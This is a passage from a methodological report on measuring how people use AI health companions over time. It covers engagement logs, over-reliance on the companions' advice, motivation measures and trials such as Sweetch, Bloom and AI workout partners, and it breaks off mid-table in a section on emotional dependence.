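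### Why falling and rising use are both ambiguous

Christensen and Mackinnon (2006), in *The Law of Attrition Revisited*, replied that low use need not mean failure. Many young people do not recognise "lousy feelings" as depression or anxiety, and a short visit to a website may help them identify what they have. "Dropouts may well be e-attainers," they wrote, meaning that people may leave because they got what they came for. Some students who stopped using the GROW coach had also met their goals.

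A woman with newly diagnosed high blood pressure might ask her companion about her readings every day for ten weeks and then stop. Perhaps she now understands the numbers and takes her tablets regularly. Or perhaps the tablets made her dizzy, so she gave them up and stopped opening an app that kept asking about them. Her usage log could look the same in both cases. Pharmacy refills or readings from her home monitor would distinguish them, and a text message asking why she stopped might too. Researchers who count every lapse as a failure, or every lapse as a success, could misclassify her.

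Rising use is also hard to interpret. Suppose a man recovering from a heart attack goes from three sessions a week to twenty-five over four months. He may be benefiting, because he has joined an exercise class and logs every workout. He may be worried, asking about each twinge in his chest and feeling calm for an hour after each answer. Or he may open the app out of habit when he wakes up and before he goes to sleep. All three could be true in the same week. His messages give some clues, since asking the same question ten times suggests worry, but briefly asking him how he felt before and after a session would give better evidence.

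### Days, minutes and sessions in real products

The best year-long record of use comes from Sweetch, an automated diabetes-prevention app that performed no worse than human coaching in a randomised trial. Sweetch sends personalised prompts and tracks weight, food and activity, but it isn't mainly conversational, so it is only partly comparable to the companions in this report. In *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) analysed 151 trial participants who were given the app and had twelve-month results. They defined engagement as the number of days each participant opened the app during the first eleven months.

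Median use was 98 days, but the middle half of participants ranged from 34 to 232 days. Some people barely opened the app and others opened it almost daily, with fewer in between. Typical monthly use declined gradually over the year. Older people used the app more. The median age was 65 in the most active third and 52 in the least active third.

Compared with the least active third, the most active third also had 3.31 times the odds of losing at least 5% of their body weight (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 9.42) and 3.57 times the odds of a meaningful fall in long-term blood sugar (1.19 to 10.75). Odds ratios can make differences sound larger than they are. If 20% of the least active third had lost that much weight, an odds ratio of 3.31 would imply about 45% of the most active third, a little over twice as many. The intervals are also wide, so the true differences could be slight or very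 large.

The middle third did not do significantly better than the least engaged third on any outcome, and engagement had no clear link with physical activity. Lalani and colleagues warn against reading the results as cause and effect, since motivated people may both open the app and lose weight. Losing weight may also lead people to use the app more, because a weight graph is more pleasant to open when the line is going down. The researchers chose their definition of engagement after the trial had ended, and they had too few successes to adjust for age. The count also leaves out people who see a prompt on their locked phone and go for a walk without opening the app.

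Lalani and colleagues suggest that the decline over the year may have happened because the novelty wore off, because people tired of changing their behaviour, or because some learned what they needed early on. Their logs can't show which of these explanations are correct.

Minutes of use are no more reliable a measure than days of use. Hippocratic AI makes an agent that phones older adults with chronic conditions and can mention things they told it in earlier calls. In *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management*, the company's researchers Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,415 calls with 4,189 patients, average age 72. Each memory the agent used was associated with 2.47 more minutes of conversation. The researchers interpret the longer calls as a sign of engagement.

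A long call also gives the agent more chances to bring up a memory, so call length may explain the number of memories. Sanz Ausin and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely, because calls with more memories were longer even among calls that used at least one. We would see the same pattern if longer calls led to more memories. Among calls that patients completed, the extra time per memory shrank to 0.54 minutes. Patients who hang up early have short calls with few memories, which could account for much of the larger figure. An older person might also stay on the line to correct an outdated memory, as one participant repeatedly had to do with the exercise coach about an ankle that had healed.

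The study did not detect higher satisfaction on calls that used more memories. But 94.3% of calls used none, and the agent asked for ratings only at the end of completed calls, so the study had little chance of finding a difference. The average patient had 1.05 calls in the data, so this large study mostly covers first calls and provides little evidence about what memory does over months.

The largest set of logs comes from Headspace, a meditation and mental health company. Its chatbot, Ebb, helps people reflect on their feelings and points them to content in the app. In *Real-World Use of a Mental Health AI Companion*, Callahan, Tanner and colleagues reported on 393,969 members who used Ebb between October 2024 and October 2025. All ten worked for Headspace at the time of the study. They describe engagement as strong and say product updates, including a fuller memory of past conversations,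 brought more people back.

The paper gives two sets of figures for the share of users who had two sessions within seven days. In its summary, the share rose from 28.5% with the first version to 50.8% with the second. In the main text, it rose from 25.8% to 35.1%. The 35.1% figure matches the number of people who used Ebb on at least two different days in a week, so the 50.8% figure may include people who opened it twice in one day. Either increase may have causes other than the updates, because Headspace did not randomly assign the versions and opened Ebb to more members at about the same time.

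Use was modest, averaging 2.9 sessions per person over the ten weeks of the second version. Callahan and colleagues contrast this with 6.1 sessions among "retained" users, but they defined retained users as people who came back, so a higher average was almost guaranteed. One account had 1,107 sessions in those ten weeks, or about 16 a day. It might belong to an employee testing the product or to someone in serious distress, and a session count is not enough to tell which.

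Some measures make retention look better than it is. McAlister, Jewell and Huberty (2026), in *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support*, found that 92.6% of sessions with an app called Mental were followed by another session from the same user, but only 69.4% of users came back after their first session. The higher figure is a share of sessions, so heavy users count for more. If nine people try an app once and a tenth has 91 sessions, 90 of the 100 sessions lead to another, and the return rate is 90% even though nine of the ten people left after one session. Studies should report the share of people still active each month, along with the median and extremes of use.

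### Over-reliance and under-reliance

To measure reliance, researchers need to know what the companion advised, whether the advice was right and what the person did. Logs usually contain only the advice, though surveys can add what people remember doing. Yun and Bickmore (2025) found that 30 of 63 people who had used chatbots for health information had followed the advice and 12 had checked it against another source. Without knowing whether the advice was right, we can't tell whether the 30 should have followed it.

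Two rates capture the difference:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong answers followed}}{\text{wrong answers given}} \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right answers not followed}}{\text{right answers given}}$$

Suppose a companion gives a user 100 answers in month 1 and 100 in month 6, and 80 are right in each month. Suppose also that when the user rejects a wrong answer, they make the right decision instead.

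| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 80 | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 74 | 82 |
| Under-reliance | 25% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 30% | 70% |
| Gap between following right and wrong advice | 45 points | 25 points |

In month 1 the user makes 74 correct decisions, 60 by following right advice and 14 by rejecting wrong advice. By month 6 the total is 82, so a study that counted only correct decisions would show improvement. But the user has become more willing to follow any advice and worse at telling good advice from bad. Over-reliance, the share of wrong advice they follow, has risen from 30% to 70%. They now follow 95% of right advice, and the gap between the two rates has shrunk from 45 points to 25.

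In month 6, users ignore 16 fewer right answers than in month 1 but follow 8 more wrong ones. They are worse off overall if following a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as ignoring a right one. Users are probably better off when they ask about recipes but may well be worse off when they ask about chest pain, so researchers should calculate the rates separately for each topic.

The rates can count agreement as reliance. If the man with the sore heel had already decided to rest, he did what the companion advised without relying on it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore counts only cases in which the person's first decision differed from the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them asked people to decide before they saw the advice. This is hard in daily life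 because people usually ask a companion before they have decided. Researchers could ask for a first guess on a few randomly chosen questions each month.

Raees and Papangelis also found that most studies treat reliance as fixed and few look at how it develops over time. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited laypeople or crowd workers, often for tasks with little at stake for them. Some questions, such as whether to give up a burdensome treatment, have no correct answer to measure reliance against. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that over-reliance on AI for such choices is harder to detect and may matter more.

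### Planting mistakes without harming anyone

A companion's real errors are too rare and scattered to compare one month with another, so researchers may need to plant some. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for workplaces. An organisation secretly adds mistakes to the AI's output and checks whether staff catch them, much as companies send employees fake scam emails. In the paper's example, an AI drafts a doctor's emails to patients and adds a small medical error to about one in a thousand. The system blocks the doctor from sending the flawed email, someone explains the drill afterwards, and doctors can suspend drills when a message is urgent.

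Nobody can stop a person at home from swallowing a tablet, so researchers shouldn't alter advice about participants' own health. They can use invented patients instead. Each month, participants might read ten short cases, clearly marked as exercises, and say what each patient should do before and after seeing the companion's answer. In one case, a man who takes a blood thinner asks about back pain, and the answer wrongly tells him that ibuprofen is fine. Half the answers are right, so rejecting them all earns no credit. As soon as participants finish, they see which answers were wrong and why. The consent form should say that some answers will contain deliberate mistakes, and people in a crisis should be able to skip the exercise.

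Participants who are told to expect mistakes look harder for them, so the exercise will probably underestimate over-reliance in daily life. It can still detect change if people stay equally alert from month to month. Practice could make them more alert, though, and Hunter and colleagues warn that people may overcorrect and start rejecting good advice. A comparison group that does the exercises only at the beginning and end would show how much the monthly testing changes behaviour. Results for individuals will also be imprecise, because with five wrong answers a month, one lucky guess changes a person's over-reliance score by 20 percentage points. Averages will be much more precise, since 200 participants would give 1,000 responses to wrong answers every month.

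### Learned dependency

People may grow over-reliant on a tool because it has usually been right and they stop checking it. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, call this *learned dependency*, meaning habitual reliance that comes from repeated use. They ran one experiment with 338 students and another with 563 paid online workers. Participants saw real hospital discharge instructions beside a version generated by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers randomly varied whether the generated version was correct or contained altered medical details, and whether its key passages were in bold. Participants then rated their trust in the generated version.

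People generally trusted the correct versions more. In the larger experiment, a person of average dependency rated them 0.20 points higher than the wrong ones on a five-point scale. Each additional point on the dependency questionnaire reduced this difference by 0.46 points, so it would roughly disappear for someone slightly under half a point above average. The students showed a similar pattern. Bold type made no difference, even when the researchers used it to highlight every altered passage.

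The experiment randomised accuracy and highlighting, but not dependency. Participants reported their own dependency in a questionnaire before the task, so the study can't show that using AI made them less discerning. People who check less may instead become more dependent. The trust and dependency questionnaires also measured similar things, and among the students the two overlapped so much that they couldn't be separated statistically. Each participant took part only once, for about ten minutes, and rated their trust without making a health decision. To show that people learn dependency, a study would need to follow new users for months and test whether the gap between how often they follow right and wrong advice shrinks as they use the companion more.

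People can reduce their over-reliance when something makes them stop and think. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students accepted 62.4% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations when they used it freely and 39.7% when they also had to reflect on their answers. If a prompt to reflect can reduce over-reliance this much, a change in the companion's design during a long study could easily look like a change in its users.

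### Is it wrong to rely on a good tool?

If a companion is right more often than its user, following it is reasonable, just as it is reasonable to rely on a pharmacist or a thermometer. In that case, checking every answer wastes time and can lead to worse decisions. In the worked example, someone who followed all 100 answers without checking would make 80 correct decisions, six more than the careful user of month 1. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that when teams answered questions with AI help, people missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. Hunter and colleagues define people as over-reliant only when they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. By that definition, many people who ask a companion about a lab result are not over-reliant, because they would not have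 done better alone.

Reliance does harm when the tool is wrong or unavailable. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that wrong advice misled people much more often when two AIs gave the same wrong answer, over 10% of the time. Expertise offers little protection. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes an experiment in which an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses, whatever they thought of AI in general or of this system's reliability, so a trust questionnaire would not have identified the doctors at risk.

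People can also lose access to a companion when a subscription lapses, a phone breaks or a company withdraws the product. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) compared people's judgments of misinformation when they had an AI's help with their later judgments of new examples alone. Talking to the AI corrected false beliefs but built no lasting skill in spotting misinformation. A study of health companions that tested people only while they were using the app would miss a similar lack of lasting skill.

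Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Few people need to work out the calories in a sandwich without help, but someone with diabetes needs to recognise low blood sugar even when their phone is dead, and someone with asthma needs to know when an attack is an emergency, a judgement ChatGPT Health often got wrong. Researchers could choose a few skills like these for each illness and test them without the companion at the start of the study and every few months afterwards. If those skills hold up while use grows, the growing reliance is much less worrying.

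## Motivation and behaviour change

Retaining a skill helps only if the person keeps using it. Someone can know how to lower their blood sugar and still not go for a walk. Developers of AI health companions usually hope to change people's behaviour permanently. To test whether a companion does this, researchers have to measure why people do healthy things, whether they do more of them, and whether they continue without the companion.

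### Why people do healthy things

Much of the research on exercise apps draws on self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan set out in the 1980s. They argued that the kind of motivation matters as well as the amount. The table lists six reasons a man with prediabetes might have for his evening walk, from least to most autonomous.

| Kind of motivation | His reason for walking |
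|---|---|
| None (amotivation) | He can't think of one |
| External | His wife gets upset if he stays in |
| Introjected | He feels guilty when he skips it |
| Identified | He believes it protects his health |
| Integrated | Being active is part of the life he wants |
| Intrinsic | He enjoys it |

Deci and Ryan call motivation from outside pressure or guilt *controlled*, and motivation from the last three reasons in the table *autonomous*. Most people have several reasons at once, so the man may walk partly to avoid arguments at home and partly because he likes the park.

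The theory also predicts that pressure turns into a person's own reasons more readily when their surroundings meet three needs. *Autonomy* is the feeling of acting by choice, *competence* is the feeling of being able to do the thing, and *relatedness* is the feeling of connection with others. A companion could support autonomy by asking whether the man would rather walk or swim. It could support competence by setting a goal slightly above what he managed last week, or undermine it by setting one he will never reach. It is much less clear whether software can meet the need for relatedness.

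### Motivation to be healthy and motivation to use the companion

Motivation to use a companion is easy to confuse with motivation to change behaviour, because a good companion may raise both. But a woman might look forward to chatting with her exercise coach every evening and walk no more than before. Another user might find the same coach tedious but put up with it because he watched his father lose a foot to diabetes. She is motivated mainly to use the companion and he is motivated mainly to exercise, so only his motivation is likely to help once the subscription ends.

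Questionnaires can mix up motivation to exercise with motivation to use the companion, because most of them ask about "this activity". If participants have just closed the app, some will rate the walking and others the chatting. Researchers can avoid this by asking about each activity separately and by name.

The best-known questionnaire of this type is the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory, which psychologists wrote for laboratory experiments. People rate statements from 1 (not at all true) to 7 (very true). The full version has 45 statements on seven topics, but according to the official guide, *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)* (2022), only the interest and enjoyment statements, such as "I enjoyed doing this activity very much," measure intrinsic motivation. The other topics, such as competence, choice and pressure, should go along with intrinsic motivation or work against it. A study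 that uses only the competence statements has therefore not measured intrinsic motivation.

According to the guide, using more than four statements per topic adds little reliability, so a long study could ask four about enjoyment every month without wearing people out. EdInstruments' *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory*, an entry in a catalogue of measures for education research, cautions that scores reflect motivation for the activity in question, not a lasting level of motivation. A high score in March is therefore evidence only about motivation in that month.

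The Treatment Self-Regulation Questionnaire measures people's reasons for a behaviour instead of their enjoyment of it, which suits health better because few people enjoy taking tablets. *Health-Care, Self-Determination Theory Packet* (Williams, Ryan and Deci, 2022) includes versions for smoking, diet, exercise and alcohol. The exercise version begins "The reason I would exercise regularly is", and people rate 15 possible endings from 1 to 7. An autonomous ending is "Because I personally believe it is the best thing for my health." A controlled one is "Because I feel pressure from others to do so." Levesque, Williams and colleagues (2007) validated the questionnaire across three health behaviours.

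Researchers can subtract the average controlled rating from the average autonomous one to get a single index. The index can hide what a companion does over time:

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous reasons | 4 | 5.5 |
| Controlled reasons | 2 | 3.5 |
| Index | 2 | 2 |

This person has gained reasons of their own and also feels more pressure, perhaps because the coach both praises and nags them. The index hasn't changed, so studies should report both averages. Because the questionnaire's opening line says "would", someone who never exercises can still rate the autonomous reasons highly. The questionnaire therefore can't replace a measure of exercise.

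Williams and colleagues also include a short questionnaire on whether patients feel that their clinicians support their choices or try to control them. Researchers can adapt its wording to other providers, so they could ask the same about a companion. In a study of people with diabetes, patients who felt that their clinic supported their autonomy felt more able to manage the illness, and those who felt more able had better blood sugar control.

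### Three premises behind the claim of lasting help

The claim that a companion helps people lastingly rests on three premises:

1. The companion makes people's motivation to look after their health more autonomous.
2. More autonomous motivation leads them to do more of what is good for them.
3. They keep doing it after the companion is gone.

To show that an AI health companion changes motivation, researchers have to randomly assign who gets it and ask both groups why they exercise, not why they use the app, at the start and at several later points. They need the later measurements because enjoying a new tool can make people enjoy exercise more at first, and that effect can fade.

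Outside research on companions, Hagger (2014) found that autonomous motivation had consistent effects on people's intentions and behaviour across several health behaviours. But behaviour can also change motivation, since people who take up running for some other reason may come to like it. A study of companions would therefore need to check whether a rise in someone's motivation in March is followed by a rise in their activity in April. It should also check whether the rise in motivation is large enough to explain the rise in activity. Suppose a companion raises autonomous motivation by half a point, and each point goes with 600 more steps a day. Motivation would then explain about 300 extra steps a day. If the companion group walks 900 more steps a day than the control group, the other 600 must come from something else, probably reminders.

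Only a withdrawal phase, in which researchers switch the companion off for everyone and keep measuring, can show whether the change outlives the tool. While the companion is running, its effect on steps combines two things:

$$\text{effect while on} = L + P \qquad \text{effect after switch-off} = L$$

Here $L$ is the lasting change in the person and $P$ is the part that depends on the companion's prompts, praise and company. If the companion group walks 1,000 more steps a day than the control group, $L$ could be 1,000 and $P$ zero, or the reverse, and the data would look the same. If the gap shrinks to 300 steps after the companion is switched off, about 300 of the 1,000 steps were lasting change. The control group has to stay in the study throughout because step counts also change for other reasons, such as people walking more in spring.

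Researchers can't isolate the effect of losing an AI health companion by studying people who quit on their own, because those people's later behaviour also reflects their reasons for quitting.

Most people stop using health apps within months, so it matters a great deal whether a companion's effects last after they stop. For a tool people keep using, it is reasonable to measure only the effects during use. Glasses are judged by how well people see while wearing them, and by the same standard a companion is effective if it keeps someone walking for as long as they use it.

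### Exercise partners for three months, then nothing

One trial did include a planned withdrawal phase. In *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual*, Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 280 students at the University of Lausanne to exercise alone, with another student, or with one of two AI partners. Both AI partners were called Alex and ran on GPT-4o. One had a human-looking avatar in a hoodie with an "AI" logo, and the other looked like a cyborg. Participants always knew that Alex was an AI.

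Everyone had a goal of 70,000 steps a week. Students with a partner could see that partner's progress and exchange messages with them. Alex replied to messages, and wrote to the student at 1 p.m. if the two had not talked for a day. It also reported its own step counts, which GPT-4o made up every hour, with instructions to challenge the student without discouraging them.

After two weeks of baseline measurement, the partners were available from late October 2024 to late January 2025. The researchers then switched off all the social features and kept counting steps for three more months, because earlier research had found that some persuasive techniques weaken intrinsic motivation, so that people do less once the techniques stop.

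Students with a human partner walked significantly more than those with the cyborg, both while the partners were active and afterwards. No other pair of groups differed significantly in steps in any phase, so students with either AI partner did not walk significantly more than those who exercised alone.

Adding up the coefficients in the paper's statistical model gives each group's average. These averages appear to be in standard deviations of weekly steps, with the solo group's starting level as zero.

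| Group | Before | With partner | After switch-off | Change, before to after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.00 | −0.11 | 0.22 | +0.22 |
| Human partner | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.27 | +0.17 |
| Cyborg AI | −0.12 | −0.33 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| Human-looking AI | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.09 | +0.02 |

Every group walked less during the partner phase than before it, and more after the switch-off, probably because of winter, holidays and exams. Without the students who exercised alone for comparison, the app would have appeared to discourage walking until it was switched off.

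Most of the human pairs' lead over the cyborg group also existed before anyone had a partner. The lead was 0.22 at baseline, 0.28 with partners and about 0.30 afterwards. With about 70 people in each group, a gap like this can arise by chance even after random assignment. So the one significant difference between groups is weak evidence that human partners get people walking.

Relative to their own starting points, both AI groups did worse than the students who exercised alone. By the last phase the shortfall was 0.12 for the cyborg group and 0.20 for the human-looking one (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.26). Silacci and colleagues list their prediction that partners would raise steps more than exercising alone as "partially supported", but the significant differences for the AI partners favoured exercising alone.

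The trial shows that the AI partners left no visible lasting gain, but it doesn't establish that an AI partner reduces walking. The statistical model allows for people having different usual levels of activity, but apparently not for people changing by different amounts over a winter. Leaving that out makes confidence intervals too narrow.

The students nonetheless reported a stronger bond with Alex than with each other. The bond is one part of the working alliance, and the researchers measured it with statements such as "I feel that Alex appreciates me." On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated it about 4.0 to 4.5 with an AI partner and 2.5 to 2.7 with a human one. The type of avatar made no significant difference. Social presence, the sense of being with someone, was about one point higher with human partners. Silacci and colleagues call this a "partnership paradox" and describe the AI alliance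 as task-focused, although the bond questions don't cover agreement on goals or tasks.

Interviews with 30 participants suggest why the human pairs scored so low. The partners were strangers, and many barely talked. One student described getting curt replies as "like reaching out and getting rejected". Such pairs are a weak standard for human support, and pairs of friends might have done much better. Alex always answered, but students had trouble competing with it. One called its step counts "arbitrary numbers", and another said that "despite all the kind words I didn't get more motivated".

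Like that student, participants overall felt a bond with the AI partner but did not walk more. The trial could not test whether the partners made motivation more autonomous, because it used the inventory's statements on competence and relatedness but not those on enjoyment. Ratings of competence rose slightly over time, but neither competence nor relatedness differed significantly between groups. According to the inventory's guide, the validity of the relatedness statements is not yet established.

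Only 128 of the 280 students synchronised their steps for the full six months, an attrition rate of 54%. Silacci and colleagues name exams, app bugs and the payment schedule as reasons. Participants received 40 of their 60 Swiss francs at the end of the partner phase, and some then left. Researchers who plan a withdrawal phase should probably hold back more of the payment until the end. They also need a way to collect step data from people who no longer have a reason to open the app.

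The trial had a stated power of 0.62 for medium-to-large effects, assuming 280 participants. If a partner had an effect of that size, a study like this would miss it 38% of the time, and it would miss smaller effects more often. Finding no difference between two groups here is therefore only weak evidence that they were equal.

### A year of automated diabetes prevention

The longest randomised evidence comes from Sweetch, a diabetes-prevention app that uses a learning algorithm to adapt its notifications to each person but doesn't hold conversations. Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, randomly referred 368 adults with prediabetes and excess weight to the app or to a remote programme with human coaches, each lasting twelve months. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention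 Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) explains that the research team did not encourage participants to take part and followed up only at six and twelve months, so use was closer to ordinary life than in most trials.

Participants succeeded if they kept their long-term blood sugar below the diabetic range and also did one of three things: lost at least 5% of their weight, lost at least 4% and were active for 150 minutes a week, or lowered their long-term blood sugar by 0.2 percentage points. In the app group, 58 of 183 people succeeded (31.7%), compared with 59 of 185 (31.9%) in the human-coached group.

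The aim was to show that the app was *noninferior*, meaning worse by no more than a margin chosen beforehand, here 15 percentage points. The estimated difference was 0.2 points, and the app was unlikely to be more than 8.2 points worse (the confidence limit), so it met that standard. The data would still fit a true success rate of 24% for the app against 32% for the comparison group, a gap that some doctors might care about.

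More people started the app than the human programme (93.4% against 82.7%), and more completed it (63.9% against 50.3%), but the same share succeeded in both groups. If everyone who succeeded had also started their programme, the success rate among starters would be 34% with the app and 39% with human coaches. That comparison isn't randomised, and the people who fitted coaching sessions into their schedules may have been keener. But it suggests that the app did well partly by getting more people to start, which is an advantage in a programme that many people never begin.

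The trial had no group without a programme, so it relies on earlier evidence that human-led programmes work. Its main outcome did not measure motivation, and participants were assessed at the end of the twelve months, without a period off the app first. The trial is good evidence that automated prompting can match human coaching on health targets for a year, but it did not test whether the change would last without the prompts.

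EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* reports a follow-up analysis of the same trial, in which participants rated their programme on a 30-item scale. Human coaching scored significantly higher than the app in every area, with the largest gap in overall satisfaction. At twelve months, 46.5% of the app group said they would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of the coached group would have preferred the app. Each person had tried only one of the two, so they had to imagine the alternative.

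The app group also started sooner, after 11 days instead of 26, and used their programme more evenly over the year. They evidently stuck with something convenient that they didn't much like. The human-coached group was more satisfied but did no better on the health targets, so satisfaction alone would have been a misleading guide to the results.

EMJ notes that the app did not try to simulate conversation or a coaching relationship, which may explain some of the gap in preference. A more conversational companion might close that gap. But the exercise-partner trial found a stronger bond with no increase in steps, so better-liked coaching may not work better.

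Few studies fall between the two. For *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to August 2026 and found 11 studies, of which only this trial was randomised. Only two tested conversational chatbots, both in adolescents and without a control group. In a non-randomised comparison of about a thousand adults, AI-personalised messages did no better than fixed messages at improving body mass index or physical activity.

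### Better beliefs, the same number of steps

The *Bloom* trial of a language-model exercise coach comes closest to testing whether conversation itself adds anything. The 28 people in the control group had nearly everything the 26 in the coached group had, including weekly plans, reminders and a lock-screen garden that grew as they completed workouts. Only the coached group had Beebo, a chatbot that discussed their goals and rearranged their plans, along with summaries and notifications that a language model wrote for them.

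Both groups became more active. Across the two groups, participants walked 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the study, and the share who met the guideline of 150 active minutes a week doubled from 36% to 72%. The conversation can't explain a gain that both groups made. The plans, reminders and payment of up to $250 might explain it. The weather might too, since the study ran in May and June and the comparison months were colder.

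At first, the control group's daily steps rose by about 690 more than the coached group's, but the coached group then narrowed the gap by about 230 daily steps each week. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect modest differences. If the trend continued for months, the coached group would overtake the control group. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis and call for studies lasting several months to a year.

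On five-point scales, the coached group's belief that their activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points, against 0.8 in the control group, and their satisfaction with how active they were rose by 1.4, against 1.0. Enjoyment rose by about the same amount in both groups (0.3 against 0.2), and confidence in being able to exercise didn't change in either. The researchers ran no significance tests on the survey answers because they had asked so many questions without firm predictions. The evidence in this study that a companion makes motivation more autonomous therefore comes largely from interviews, in which coached participants talked about going at their own pace and not feeling pressured.

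People in both groups credited their exercise mostly to the plans, the notifications and the garden. Several valued Beebo for moving a missed workout to another day or swapping a walk for a bike ride. Others found it too lenient, and one said the AI "kind of was talking me out of doing the work". Supporting someone's autonomy can look the same as going easy on them, but the difference should show in their behaviour over months, because people with their own reasons to exercise should carry on after a bad week.

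Coached participants spent 5.6 times as long in the app, but their daily use fell from about seven minutes on the first day to two and a half minutes on the last. The extra time did not clearly lead to more activity, which is another reason to distinguish motivation to use a companion from motivation to exercise.

### When the novelty wears off

*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tracked motivation daily. Short AI-generated videos showed each participant's face on a fitter person doing the same exercise. For four weeks, one group watched their videos before doing wall-sits and crunches until they could do no more, while a control group did the exercises without videos. The videos tailored encouragement to the individual, as a companion might, but they weren't a companion.

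Enjoyment and the feeling of competence, both measured with the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory, rose sharply in the video group, peaked between days 5 and 7, and then fell towards the control group's level. But in the last week, the video group's improvement in performance since day 1 was still 31 percentage points greater than the control group's for wall-sits and 28 points greater for crunches. The video group had improved faster in the first two weeks, and after that the two groups progressed at about the same pace.

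The boost in motivation seen in the first week had almost disappeared by the last, so a study's result would have depended on when it measured motivation. He and colleagues argue that participants had adopted the image in the video as their own standard, which kept them going once the excitement faded. Participants' measured confidence in exercising rose over the study, which fits this explanation.

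A simpler explanation for at least part of the lasting lead is that people who push harder for two weeks become stronger, so they can do more crunches in week four even if they are no more motivated. Counting the days people chose to exercise would be a better test of motivation, and so would a period without the videos. The participants watched the videos every day, so the study doesn't show that the new standard lasts without them.

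The number of active participants fell from 31 to 15 over the four weeks. People in the control group who stayed to the end had enjoyed the exercises more at the start than those who left, while the video group showed no such difference. He et al. reason that this made their comparison strict, because the videos were compared with an unusually keen control group. With only about 15 people left, though, one or two very keen participants could shift any of these averages.

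### What people report and what sensors record

In the *Bloom* trial, questionnaire and watch measurements of activity agreed well on average. Scores on a standard activity questionnaire rose by 334 in the coached group and 345 in the control group. The scores are minutes multiplied by intensity, so if moderate exercise counts as 4, both groups gained about 85 minutes a week. Participants' watches recorded 13.2 extra minutes of exercise a day, or about 92 a week.

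Averages can agree even when individuals are far off, because one person's overestimate can cancel out another's underestimate. According to the guide to the *Intrinsic Motivation Inventory (IMI)*, people's ratings of their interest or effort usually correlate with their behaviour at only about 0.4, so the two share about 16% of their variation. In one experiment it describes, people whose self-esteem was at stake kept working on a task in their free time, but how long they continued was unrelated to how much they said they enjoyed it. The guide concludes that researchers can be confident motivation is intrinsic only if free choice and reported enjoyment go together.

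Companions can also change what people count as exercise. One coached *Bloom* participant didn't think of gardening as activity until the app helped her see that digging holes was exercise. That may well be good for her, but on a questionnaire she will now report more exercise for the same week. The control group has had no such conversation, so the companion would appear to increase activity even if nobody moved more. This is the same response shift that affects trust scores. Random assignment doesn't remove it because the companion itself causes it.

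Sensors don't change their definitions, but they miss a lot.

| Behaviour | What a device can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Steps, from a phone | Steps taken while the phone is on a desk |
| Exercise | Movement and heart rate, from a watch | Days without the watch, and much strength training |
| Taking tablets | Openings of a pill bottle with an electronic cap | Whether the person swallowed the tablet |
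| Eating | Weight, from a connected scale | What the person ate |

The exercise-partner trial measured activity with phone step counts, so a student who left the phone in a locker and played basketball for an hour would have appeared inactive. In the diabetes-prevention trial, participants wore a wrist monitor for seven consecutive days each month. This reduced the burden on them, but some may have been more active than usual on those days.

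A long study can check self-reports against sensor data. If reported activity rises but recorded activity doesn't, researchers can ask participants what they now count as exercise, since the companion may have changed their beliefs but not their habits. If recorded activity rises but participants report no change, they may be walking more without thinking about it, which could be the start of a habit. Sensors matter most after the companion is switched off, because people who have stopped exercising are the least likely to answer a questionnaire about it.

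## Emotional wellbeing and dependence on the companion

Researchers measure emotional wellbeing (general mood, anxiety, loneliness and satisfaction) mostly by asking people how they feel, because a watch can't record whether someone is lonely or frightened. Other events, such as a divorce or a new diagnosis, can change it far more than a companion does. Most of the long studies followed people who used general chatbots such as ChatGPT or social companions such as Character.AI, not health products, so their results apply only partly to AI health companions.

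### Relief tonight and wellbeing next month

A man waiting for biopsy results may feel calmer after twenty minutes with a companion and be just as anxious the next morning. If this happens every evening for two months, the companion has given him momentary relief many times without any lasting change. Researchers measure relief by asking about mood just before and after a conversation. To measure lasting change, they ask how people have felt over the past week or two and repeat the question months later.

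In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people an emotional-support companion for 14 days. Participants held 1,093 sessions, or about four a day each. They felt more positive after guided conversations than before them, and those who came to a session anxious left it less tense. People often check in when something has upset them, and most upsets fade anyway, so without a comparison group the study can't show how much of the relief came from the companion.

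### Dependence, attachment and heavy use

*Emotional dependence* means needing the companion to manage one's feelings and being distressed when it is unavailable. The easiest way to distinguish it from similar states is to imagine how the user would react if the companion stopped working for three days. The table shows this for a woman with rheumatoid arthritis.

| | Before the outage | During the outage |
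|---|---|---|
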